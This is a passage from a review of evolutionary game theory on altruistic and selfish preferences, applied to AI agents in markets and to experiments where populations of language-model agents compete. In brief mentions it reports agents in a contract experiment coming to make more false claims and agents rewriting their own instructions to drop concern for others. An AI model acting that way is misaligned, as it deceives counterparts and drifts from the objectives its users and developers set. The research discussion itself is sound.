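They prove that the second pattern is general. Every equilibrium among agents of the second kind is also an equilibrium among altruists with weight s. This also holds when partners can take different roles instead of randomising.

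However, altruists can have other equilibria, and newcomers can invade some of these. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both use an old communication standard, 2 each if both use a new one, and nothing if their standards differ. A population of altruists can get stuck on the old standard, since an altruist that switched alone would harm both itself and its partner. If s is above 1/2, newcomers that use the new standard meet each other often enough to earn more than 1 on average, so they spread. Homo moralis would not get stuck, because it considers what would happen if everyone switched. But once the new standard has taken over, altruists are stable too.

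In an earlier version of their critique, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) also found a counterexample to the theorem as Alger and Weibull stated it, in which newcomers that randomise slightly above and below the residents' contribution earn slightly more than the residents. They suggest repairing the theorem by excluding such newcomers. They also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences together explain human morality, because people behave morally towards strangers, are better than other species at working out what others want, and are not unusual among animals in how often they interact with relatives.

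Alger and Weibull's (2022) correction, *Evolution and Kantian morality*, deals with part of this. It concerns a 2016 theorem for larger groups, whose proof assumed that equilibria exist. Under a condition that guarantees them, Alger and Weibull show that homo moralis with the right degree of morality can invade populations that behave differently. They also give a rock-paper-scissors example in which homo moralis has no equilibrium and would have been both stable and unstable under the old theorem. The correction does not cite Akdeniz and colleagues or discuss whether altruists do as well.

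The dispute matters more for explaining moral reasoning than for deciding whether altruistic agents can last. Both accounts imply that selfish agents fail under assortment whenever selfish play differs from a rare newcomer's best strategy, and that an altruism weight equal to s produces stable behaviour in the games considered so far.

### When agents choose their partners

In these models, something outside the agents decides who meets whom. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let agents decide for themselves. Before they act, partners can agree on what each will do, and they can use a coin flip or a similar device to assign roles. Matching settles when two conditions hold:

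- no agent would gain by breaking its agreement with its partner;
- no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners and pair up under another agreement that neither would break.

Agents judge these options by their own preferences, while material payoffs determine which types spread. Wang and Wu call a type dominant if it earns at least as much as any rival in every settled outcome, whatever each type's share of the population.

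In the donation game, with visible preferences, partner choice separates altruists from selfish agents completely (own arithmetic). An altruist of weight 1/2 values a match with another altruist at 3 and a match with a selfish agent at 0.5, so altruists leave selfish partners for each other. Selfish agents would prefer altruists, but no altruist will stay with them. Two selfish agents cannot agree to cooperate, because each would break the agreement. Altruists therefore earn 2 and selfish agents 0, and partner choice alone brings assortment to 1.

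More generally, Wang and Wu prove that a type loses to some rival if the agreement that two of its members like best does not maximize their combined material payoff. Selfish agents lose in the donation game for this reason, but not in every game. When one agent can do the job alone, two selfish agents can flip a coin to decide who does it. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, and each averages 2.5, the most that any pair can get with equal shares.

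In that game, a full altruist (weight 1) cares only that the pair's total is 5, so it will do the job every time for a selfish partner that never does it. The altruist earns 2 and its partner 3, but it has no reason to leave. Wang and Wu report that no fixed blend of an agent's own payoff and the pair's total succeeds in every game, for any altruism weight from 0 to 1.

They identify two kinds of preference that do succeed in every game when types are visible. *Morally constrained selfish* agents care about their own payoff, but only if the pair's total is as high as possible. They insist on efficient play, and one that keeps getting the smaller share can leave and split the total evenly with another of its kind. *Parochial efficient* agents want the pair's total to be as high as possible, but only if the partner is of their own type. They get nothing they value from anyone else, so they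 pair off with each other. Some may earn less than their partners, but the difference goes to another agent of the same type.

Only the parochial kind is sure to succeed when types are hidden. Wang and Wu assume that agents then match by public labels and have correct beliefs about how common each type is under each label. A morally constrained selfish agent may stay in a poor match because a stranger that accepts its offer could be another type and behave badly. A parochial agent places no value on its match with an outsider, so it loses nothing by seeking a new partner. Wang and Wu show that in every settled outcome agents match only within their own label, and that play is efficient under any label that may include parochial agents.

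Wang and Wu's result describes the outcome of sorting, but they do not model the process that leads to it. In the donation game, selfish agents never cooperate, so play under a label shared by selfish and parochial agents cannot be efficient. A settled outcome must therefore already have labels that separate them. If selfish agents can keep acquiring the parochial agents' label, the population may never settle, and the earlier calculations on faking apply.

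### What would sort AI agents

Many AI agents are copies of a few models, but wide use of an altruistic model does not by itself create assortment. Suppose that 80 percent of the assistants in a market run an altruistic model and the rest are selfish. If matching is random, both kinds meet altruists 80 percent of the time, so s is zero and the selfish assistants keep their usual lead of 1 (the arithmetic in this part is again original). Assortment would arise if the market tended to match copies of a model with each other, because selfish assistants on other models would then meet the altruists less often.

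Even then, matching agents by model protects altruists from selfish developers but not from selfish users. Suppose a marketplace always pairs copies of the same model. If a developer releases a selfish model, its copies meet only each other and earn 0, while copies of an altruistic model earn 2. But if one user gives a copy of the altruistic model selfish instructions, that copy keeps meeting altruists and earns 3.

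Alger and Weibull's formulas for schools and families can be combined to estimate how much assortment remains when some users change their agents. Suppose that copies of the same model meet in a share v of matches, and that each user keeps the developer's default with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random agent from the whole population. Assortment is then vρ². If v is 0.9, assortment falls below 1/3 once about 39 percent of users copy a random agent instead of keeping the default. Users who deliberately choose selfish instructions would do more damage than users who copy at random.

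Three arrangements could tie matching more closely to an agent's objective. An identity check helps only if what it verifies, such as a user's name or an agent's model, predicts behaviour. A check that covers the agent's instructions would be a better guide to its objective. An allow-list, which names the agents that a user's assistant may deal with, can sort agents by conduct if it drops any that defect and they cannot return under new names. Agents that can read each other's code could refuse partners whose code is selfish.

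A closed platform, which admits only approved agents, can still give altruists an advantage if it admits some selfish agents by mistake. Suppose it admits every altruist and a fraction of the selfish agents, members meet at random, and excluded agents meet only each other and earn 0. The table gives the share of altruists in the whole population above which altruists earn more on average than selfish agents.

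| Selfish agents that the platform admits | Altruists needed in the population |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 67% or more | no share is enough |

The altruists have an advantage only because the platform keeps some selfish agents out. Selfish members still earn 1 more than altruistic members. If members compare results only with each other, they will copy the selfish ones, and the altruists will disappear from the platform. To prevent this, the platform would need to check agents again whenever users change their instructions, not only when they join. Dividing agents into small groups also raises assortment and protects cooperators in some simulations, but selfish members have the same advantage within each group.

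These arrangements can also exclude altruists. An altruistic assistant from a little-known developer may be on nobody's allow-list and fail every platform's check. If its only available partners are selfish agents that others have turned away, it earns −1 in every match, and users will abandon it.

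## How selection reaches deployed AI agents

Selection acts on AI agents only where somebody copies the ones that earn more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes two processes that shape how AI agents behave. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights to improve its score in training, resembles the development of a single organism. The choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban resemble natural selection. The paper also distinguishes selection from competition, which can exist where nothing adapts. An altruistic agent that loses 1 point in every match may still be in use next year if nobody replaces it.

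Copying can happen in at least four ways.

| Channel | What spreads | Who copies it | What they usually go by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users switch | A model or a general instruction | Users | Their own results, price, reputation |
| Firms replace agents | The instructions of the agents they keep | The firm | Profit per agent |
| Developers retrain | Behaviour stored in the weights | The developer | Ratings, usage, training scores |
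| Agents rewrite their instructions | Whatever the agent keeps or adds | The agent itself | Whether it reached its goal |

### Users who switch

Users most closely resemble the imitators in the earlier models. Willis and colleagues assume that a user can learn which model and attitude a peer with a higher payoff has chosen, but not the exact strategy that the peer's assistant follows. Copying among users can therefore reduce altruism only if altruism depends on something they copy. If it comes from a model's training and users copy only each other's prompts, copying will not remove it.

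In the donation game, a selfish agent earns its user 1 more per match than an altruistic one. A developer could still keep users on an altruistic model by making it cheaper by more than 1 per match, but would have to keep paying for the discount as long as selfish rivals were available. A trusted brand has the same effect if users value it at more than 1 per match.

Defaults can also preserve altruism. Under the imitation rule from the first section, the altruists' share x falls at the rate x(1 − x). If selfish users also return to an altruistic default at a rate n, for example because updates reset their settings, the share changes at the rate (1 − x)(n − x) and settles at n. If n is 0.3, altruists settle at 30 percent of the population. They then average −0.1 per match and selfish agents average 0.9, so users who keep the default do worse than those who switch (own arithmetic).

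### Firms that replace their agents

A firm that runs many agents can shut down the least profitable and copy the instructions of the rest. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye et al., 2026) describes a small version of this process. Twenty agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, and nobody told them how the market worked. Each answer earned 100 units of currency. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one from the five most profitable agents.

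In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, and the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 percent. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but each token (the unit of text that a model writes) cost 1, and the share of correct answers fell from 37 to 10 percent. Agents that wrote less also got more answers wrong, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy.

Altruism could disappear in the same way. A conditional altruist has to check its partner, and checking uses tokens, so a firm that only wanted to cut its computing bill might remove the check. Rewording can also change behaviour without selection. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The change was not statistically significant over ten runs, but they could not rule out that the model rewording the prompts favoured more elaborate ones.

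A firm that judges agents one by one can also harm itself. Suppose it runs five altruists and five selfish agents, paired at random in the donation game. The altruists average 0.33 and the selfish agents 1.67, so the firm would replace the altruists first. But each altruist adds 2 to the firm's total, so replacing one with a selfish agent lowers that total from 10 to 8 (own arithmetic). A firm that compared whole teams would keep the altruists. Profit also has less influence where a contract or law governs how the firm's agents must behave.

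### Developers that retrain, and agents that rewrite themselves

Developers retrain models on signals they can collect, such as users' ratings. A user can rate an answer immediately but may learn only months later that the assistant accepted a bad deal, so the behaviour that earns good ratings may not have the highest material payoff. Pilgrim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully.

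How a developer scores an interaction matters as much as the signal. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting agents by relative performance can favour traits such as spite, because one agent's loss becomes another's gain. In the donation game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and its lead over its partner by 4, but raises the pair's total by 2. Training on the total would therefore teach agents to cooperate, while training on the lead would teach them to defect even if cooperating did not reduce their own payoff. A developer that trains on the total can keep a prosocial default, but its users lose out whenever their partners use selfish models.

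An agent that rewrites its own instructions can change without copying a rival. An altruistic agent could drop its concern for others after a few bad deals, just as the agents in Ying and colleagues' contract experiment came to make more false claims. But an agent that compares its result with what it could have earned has no reason to hurt a partner at its own expense, whereas an agent ranked against its partner may have one. Developers can also prevent some changes by locking part of an agent's instructions.

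### When one provider advises many users

A developer whose model serves many users may have a selfish reason to recommend cooperation, because its users often meet each other. In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) study providers that tell their users what to do and aim to maximize those users' total payoff. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get −2 each and two defectors get −4 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90 percent of users and a rival advises the other 10 percent.

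The large provider recommends cooperation because its users mostly meet each other, while the small one recommends defection because its users mostly meet cooperators. The large provider's users get an average payoff of −2.3, and the small provider's users get −0.4.

In the donation game (own arithmetic), if a provider advises a share p of all users, each of its users who cooperates loses 1 and gives the provider's users 3p on average. Recommending cooperation therefore raises their total only if p is above 1/3, which is again c/b. If a provider with 90 percent of users recommends cooperation and one with 10 percent recommends defection, the large provider's users average 1.7 and the small provider's 2.7.

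Shaki and colleagues hold each provider's market share fixed and leave switching between providers to future work. If users move towards the provider whose users earn more, the outcome depends on the number of rivals. With one rival, users leave the large provider until the rival has a third of the market. The rival then recommends cooperation too, and everyone earns 2. With ten small rivals that grow equally, the large provider falls to a third while each rival still has less than 7 percent, so every provider ends up recommending defection.

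Providers that deal with each other over a long period can also sustain cooperation by punishing those that deviate. But a provider sees only how other users acted, not who advised them. Shaki and colleagues propose a scheme that inspects providers in turn. The inspected provider issues test instructions at random times, and the others know from its market share how large a change in users' actions it could cause alone. A larger change clears that provider, because another must have deviated at the same time. The others punish it if changes it could have caused alone occur too often. With patient providers, this scheme can approximately sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. That includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also much worse outcomes.

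Research on the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best total result, also holds the population fixed. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives each player an altruism weight and calculates how bad equilibria can be. In congestion games, where players slow each other down on shared routes, the worst-case bound gets worse as altruism rises, but in a simpler class of these games it improves. These bounds cover the total for all players, whereas selection depends on how altruists do compared with selfish players. The bounds also take the altruism weights as given, so they cannot show whether a mix of altruists and selfish agents will last. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* acknowledges the same limit in its model.

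### Giving an agent an objective other than one's own

Users can also choose an agent's objective themselves, without copying anyone. Schelling's point that limiting one's own choices can help also applies to a negotiator who sends an agent with instructions that rule out concessions. In the 1980s, John Vickers, and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, applied the idea to company owners who reward their managers for something other than profit. Economists call this strategic delegation.

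In one example from the externality game (own arithmetic, with k = 1/2 and m = 1), the other side runs a selfish agent that can see its partner's objective. A user who cares only about his own payoff earns 0.4444 with a selfish agent. With an altruism weight of 0.26, his agent earns him 0.4464, the most he can get, because the other agent works harder in response. If both users choose weights this way, both settle on 1/3.

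A calculating user would choose the same weight that selection favours, which is the one with the highest material payoff given how the partner replies. In the shared service, both users would therefore choose spiteful agents and earn less than they would with selfish ones. A user could also commit an agent to a fixed action, like the agents of DiGiovanni and colleagues.

Delegation works in these examples because the partner can see the agent's objective. Michael Katz asked in 1991 what happens to this advantage when rivals cannot see the contract. In the example with k = 1/2, a secret weight of 0.26 earns the user 0.4425, less than a selfish agent would earn him, because the partner does not raise its effort. A user whose instructions are secret therefore does best to give the agent his own objective.

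He could earn even more, 0.4484, by publishing an altruistic instruction but running a selfish agent, provided the partner believes the instruction. A partner that expects this will ignore any instruction it cannot verify, so nobody gains from publishing one.

Agents that learn can restore the advantage without disclosure. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each enter their goals into an automated agent and let it play many rounds. The agents use regret-minimising algorithms, which in the long run do about as well as the best single action would have done against what the others actually played. Users often gain by misreporting their goals to these agents.

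In the main example, two firms sell the same product at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. The example shows what happens when the firms report different costs to their agents.

| Reported costs | Output | Profit of the first firm | Profit of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 each | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| First reports 3/8, second reports 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
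| Both report 2/5 | 1/5 each | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If a firm understates its costs to its agent, the agent produces too much, and the rival's agent learns to produce less. Once both firms understate their costs, neither gains by changing its report, and both earn less than if they had told the truth. The game has the same form as the shared service, with k = −1 and m = 1/2. An agent that believes its costs are 2/5 behaves like one of Heifetz and colleagues' overconfident agents that overestimates m by a fifth (own arithmetic).

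The rival's agent never sees the false report. It responds only to what its partner does, like the earlier agents that reply to each other's last move. Delegation can therefore keep its advantage despite the secrecy when agents meet many times.

Misreporting does not always make both sides worse off. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can gain if only he misreports, but if both misreport, they do as well as if both had been honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users gain. Kolumbus and Nisan show that a player with a dominant action, one that is best whatever the other player does, gains from misreporting if moving first would change the outcome. In the donation game, moving first would change nothing against a selfish agent, which defects anyway, so a user has no reason to misreport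 to make his own agent care about the selfish one.

### People who meet cooperative machines

Many agents deal with people, who may treat a cooperative machine differently from a cooperative person. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares 600 participants in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American data come from a study that Karpus and others published in 2021, and the Japanese data date from the summer of that year, so all of this evidence predates ChatGPT.

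Each participant played one game once, for money, against another person or an AI agent. The researchers said that the AI was being developed to reason much as people do. Some participants played a prisoner's dilemma and others a trust game. In the trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

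Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI than with people, although they expected the two to be about equally cooperative. They felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. Participants in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either, contrary to the researchers' prediction that they would exploit machines too. The experiment used single encounters between strangers, so its results may not describe how people treat an agent they deal with every week.

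The trust game shows how people's treatment of machines could decide which agents last. An agent that always trusts as first player earns 70 if the person reciprocates and 0 otherwise, while an agent that stops earns 30 either way. Trusting therefore earns more on average only if more than about 43 percent of people reciprocate (own arithmetic). If users compared results, the same trusting agent could spread in one country and disappear in another, depending on how often people there reciprocate.

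Disclosure may make this problem worse. According to the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a 2019 study found that people cooperated less with a cooperative bot when they were told it was a bot. Revealing that an agent is a machine is different from revealing its objective, but most people would probably learn that it is a machine first. The review also cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines. It concludes that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

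Language models may not adjust well to people who exploit them. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or another person, describes an earlier study in which models cooperated at high rates, often unconditionally. The models hardly responded to how likely the game was to continue or how much cooperation earned, while people respond strongly to both. An agent like this would keep cooperating even when cooperation no longer benefited its user, until the user replaced it.

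### People and agents as two populations

The models in earlier sections have a single population whose members are both partners and rivals, but people and AI agents are better described as two populations. A user who is unhappy with an assistant compares it with other assistants, not with the people it dealt with. An agent that people exploit is therefore at risk of being replaced only if other agents do better with the same people.

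In the two-agent society described earlier, an agent gained from spite because the partner it hurt was also its rival. If the partner is a person, hurting them does not improve the agent's standing among agents, so spite can succeed only by changing what the person does.

*Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model of Dekel and colleagues to players drawn from separate populations, each with its own payoffs and selection. When preferences are visible, an outcome can be stable only if it is Pareto-efficient, meaning no change would benefit one side without harming another. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, as in a single population.

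An efficient outcome can divide payoffs unfairly. Suppose AI agents always cooperate in the donation game and people cooperate half the time. Agents then average 0.5 and people 2.5. This is efficient because any change that raised the agents' payoff would lower people's (own arithmetic). In a single population, everyone who took the same action would earn the same, so this division between two groups that never compete could not arise there.

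Cooperation is also harder to start. Tu and Juang find that newcomers who recognise each other can still disturb mutual defection, but they now have to appear among both agents and people. Suppose a few agents cooperate only with people they recognise as newcomers, recognise them with probability p, and never make mistakes. Newcomers among people do the same with agents. Each of these agents earns 2p times the share of people who are newcomers (own arithmetic). If no people are newcomers, it earns nothing extra, however many agents are.

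A firm can replace thousands of agents in a day, while people's habits may take years to change, so agents will mostly adapt to people as they are. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) instead models how people adapt to agents. In its model, people imitate successful players in a population that includes AI agents with fixed behaviour. When people respond weakly to differences in payoff, agents that help everyone raise cooperation among people more than agents that help only cooperators do. When people respond strongly, agents that help only cooperators do better, presumably because people are then quicker to notice that the other agents also help defectors.

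*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, a 2024 study, simulates people and agents who contribute to a common pot. People cooperated more when each agent copied the behaviour of the person it dealt with, and this effect grew as agents replaced more of the players. A regulation requiring every agent to cooperate did not lead people to cooperate, and neither did leaving agents unregulated. Pires and Santos (2025) find that even a few interactions with a fixed agent can help people agree on when refusing to cooperate is justified, which supports cooperation based on reputation.

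The agents in these three models keep their behaviour whatever they earn, which implies that someone maintains the agents. An agent that copies people would be easier to maintain than one that always cooperates. In the donation game, both earn 2 from a person who always cooperates, but against a person who always defects, the copying agent earns about 0 and the cooperating agent earns −1. A selfish agent would still earn 3 from a person who always cooperates, so users would have a reason to switch to it unless people stopped cooperating with agents that defect.

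## Experiments with competing populations of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents under the kind of selection that the theory describes. Agents with different models or instructions play a game, and the setups that earn more become more common. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early example. In its game, one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Donors had information about the recipient's reputation. Each generation had twelve agents. The six that earned the most survived, and six new agents wrote their strategies after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those on Gemini 1.5.

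All these agents had the same goal of finishing with as many units as possible, so no altruistic type competed with a selfish one. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, Vallinder and Hughes also acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies, regardless of which strategies earn the most.

### Hundreds of assistants in three games

Willis and colleagues made prosocial and selfish agents compete directly in a population of 512 simulated users. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that was altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, which they call the Collective attitude. The other half asked for one that was individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish, which they call the Selfish attitude. Each model described its strategy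 in words and then translated it into code, which played the game without consulting the model again. The models wrote 512 strategies for every combination of model, attitude and game.

Each game lasted 20 rounds, and in each round a player either cooperated or defected:

- In the public goods game, a player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and all players share the result equally.
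- In the collective risk game, every player receives 2 if at least half of them contribute. Players that do not contribute also keep 1.
- In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone defects in the first round, the stock is gone for good.

In each generation, assistants played four games in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to copy the peer's model and attitude. A user who switched received a new strategy from the set for that model and attitude. Each user's model and attitude also had a 0.25 percent chance per generation of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

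The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the total payoff of all players, on a scale from the lowest attainable total (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent).

| Game | Group size | Collective share | Welfare | Most common setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
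| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

Selfish assistants dominated in groups of 64 in all three games. If payoffs had no influence on copying, the random changes would keep the collective share at about half on average. Collective assistants did better than that only in the common pool game with groups of four. The 23 percent welfare in the collective risk game is below the 24 percent scored by a group in which nobody ever contributes. Such a group scores above zero because the lowest total comes from a group one contributor short of the threshold (own arithmetic).

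The assistants saw only how many of the other players had cooperated in each earlier round, not who had cooperated or what instructions the others had. This is close to the theory's case of hidden preferences, in which a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. In large groups, play came close to an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. The population did not reach the collective risk game's second kind of equilibrium, in which exactly half the players contribute and the group earns as much as it can.

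In small groups, welfare was higher than this theory predicts. The only equilibrium outcome of the public goods game is that nobody contributes in any round, yet groups of four reached 65 percent of the attainable welfare range. One reason is that the selfish assistants did not maximise their payoffs as the theory assumes. They ran code that a model had written when prompted with the word "selfish" or a synonym, and Gemini's code often cooperated in the first round. Even groups with only Gemini's selfish strategies kept welfare fairly high in this game, while groups with only GPT's selfish strategies earned close to the minimum.

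### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues attribute the results in small groups to group selection. A group of four is more likely than a group of 64 to contain only collective assistants by chance. If such groups do much better than others, users copy their members, even though collective assistants earn less than selfish ones in mixed groups.

One weakness of this explanation is that groups form at random, so collective and selfish assistants are equally likely to land among collective partners. Assortment is therefore zero, and lucky groups should give neither attitude an advantage on average. A test by Willis and colleagues also counts against the explanation. When assistants played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which evens out luck, the collective share changed by at most two percentage points in any of the six cases.

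Group size also changes how much a player loses by cooperating (own arithmetic). In the public goods game, a contributor loses half of its contribution in a group of four and 97 percent of it in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, if every other player contributes half the time, a player's contribution has a 38 percent chance of deciding whether a group of four reaches its threshold, but only a 10 percent chance in a group of 64.

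Small groups also let players influence each other. In the public goods game, the collective strategies of Claude and GPT resembled the rule "cooperate if at least one of three partners cooperated in the last round", and Gemini's resembled a rule that requires all three. One player's decision to contribute can therefore change what the others do next in a group of four, whereas in a group of 64 it changes the number of cooperating partners they see by only one out of 63. The externality game is similar in that an altruist gains only if its partner responds to what it does.

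### Repeated games between pairs

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studied games between pairs, where each player knows exactly what its partner did, using a test from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Four models each wrote strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector that meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Every pair of strategies played 1,000 rounds.

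Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of 12 agents with a Moran process. At each step, one agent reproduces, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen agent. This repeats until all agents have the same attitude. The table gives the percentage of 500 runs that ended with only aggressive agents, for the plainest of three prompt styles. In the runs with noise, each action had a 10 percent chance of flipping to its opposite.

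| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

When all types of agent started in equal numbers and there was no noise, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral agents won most often in the other two. Aggressive agents always won less often than chance would predict, even when they started with eight of the twelve places.

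Among GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, cooperative ones earned 3.00 per round with each other and aggressive ones earned 1.08 against them, so a cooperative population resists aggressive newcomers. An aggressive population does not resist cooperative newcomers, because aggressive strategies earned 1.02 with each other and cooperative ones earned 1.07 against them. The cooperative strategies were conditional altruists, which cooperated with each other in every round but with aggressive strategies in only 3 percent of rounds. They could identify an aggressive partner within a few of the thousand rounds, without seeing its instructions.

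Noise weakens this defence because a strategy that retaliates also retaliates against accidents. Noise increased the share of aggressive outcomes in all twelve combinations from an equal start. When aggressive agents started as the majority and there was noise, they won 52 to 77 percent of runs.

In the Self-Refine prompt style, a model criticises its strategy and rewrites it. This made aggressive strategies more successful relative to cooperative ones in all four models, partly by making them less aggressive. Claude's refined aggressive strategies earned 2.43 per round with each other, so they must have cooperated most of the time. Their success is weak evidence about whether selection favours aggression, because they behaved much like the cooperative strategies.

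Willis and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 Mini and got the opposite result. Its selfish strategies took over the public goods and collective risk games in groups of 64, but its cooperative strategies won most often in pairs. Zúñiga Bolívar compares his results with an earlier report from Willis and colleagues and leaves open whether the selection rule or the population size explains the difference. The number of players in each game could also explain it, because an agent that stops cooperating punishes only the defector in a pair but everyone in a group of 64.

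The study is limited because it uses one set of strategies per model. Each model wrote the code for its own strategies, so coding skill could be mistaken for attitude. Zúñiga Bolívar also warns against attributing differences between models to the companies that made them, since Google's two models differed more from each other than some models from different companies did.

Other studies also find that cooperation can survive selection when it rests on more than goodwill. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for contracts and other methods of sustaining cooperation, let mixed societies of models adapt towards their better-performing members. It reports cooperative outcomes 90 to 100 percent of the time with these methods in place. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* had 50 GPT-4o agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks while their prompts evolved over 100 generations. Cooperation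 persisted throughout, but its stability depended heavily on the network's shape and on whether the prompts were in English, French or Hindi.

### Beating the table but not the population

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how the number of agents affects which agents spread. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group misses its target of 120 units, or 20 per player, all players lose their remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

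Huynh and colleagues tested five models. Most contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. The table gives the average contribution per player at zero risk under three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, only own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
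| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

A contribution at zero risk helps nobody, so concern for others cannot explain it. Huynh and colleagues describe such contributions as a default. Several models also correctly identified which choice had the higher expected payoff at different levels of risk, yet kept contributing the same amount. An agent that looks altruistic in such games may therefore have no positive altruism weight and may only be repeating a habit that the prompt triggers.

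Huynh and colleagues then put two models in the same group, in every combination, and used each model's earnings to calculate which would become most common if agents copied successful peers. In a population of six, where everyone plays in one group, Qwen did best. It typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. In a population of 30 with random groups, Gemini, which contributed exactly 2 in every round, did best at moderate and high risk.

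A simplified example shows how population size reverses the result (own arithmetic). Six Gemini players reach the target exactly and keep 20 units each. If Qwen replaces one of them and skips the last round, the group misses the target with a total of 118. At p = 0.9, Qwen's expected payoff is then 2.2 units, far below the 20 it would have kept by contributing in the last round. But each Gemini player expects only 2.0, so in a population of six the others copy Qwen.

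In a population of 30 with one Qwen player, most Gemini players are in groups without Qwen and still earn 20. Gemini players average 16.9 overall, compared with Qwen's 2.2. Even with seven agents, Gemini players average 5.0 because each is sometimes in a group without Qwen. Huynh and colleagues found that the switch occurs at seven or eight agents, which fits this account. It also fits the theory of hidden preferences, in which selfishness is safe from such rivals only when there are many subgroups.

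At low risk (p = 0.1), Qwen did best in both populations because missing the target matters little. In the one-table population at p = 0.9, selection reduced the share of games that reached the target to 47 percent, compared with 76 percent when the model is picked at random.

Huynh and colleagues calculated these results from measured payoffs rather than observing a population that changed as it played. They assume that new types arrive rarely. The winner changes if selection is weak or if one of the five models is absent. They tested one game, in English, with one model per company. They also cite a 2026 study by Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

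### Altruistic, selfish and mixed groups sharing a resource

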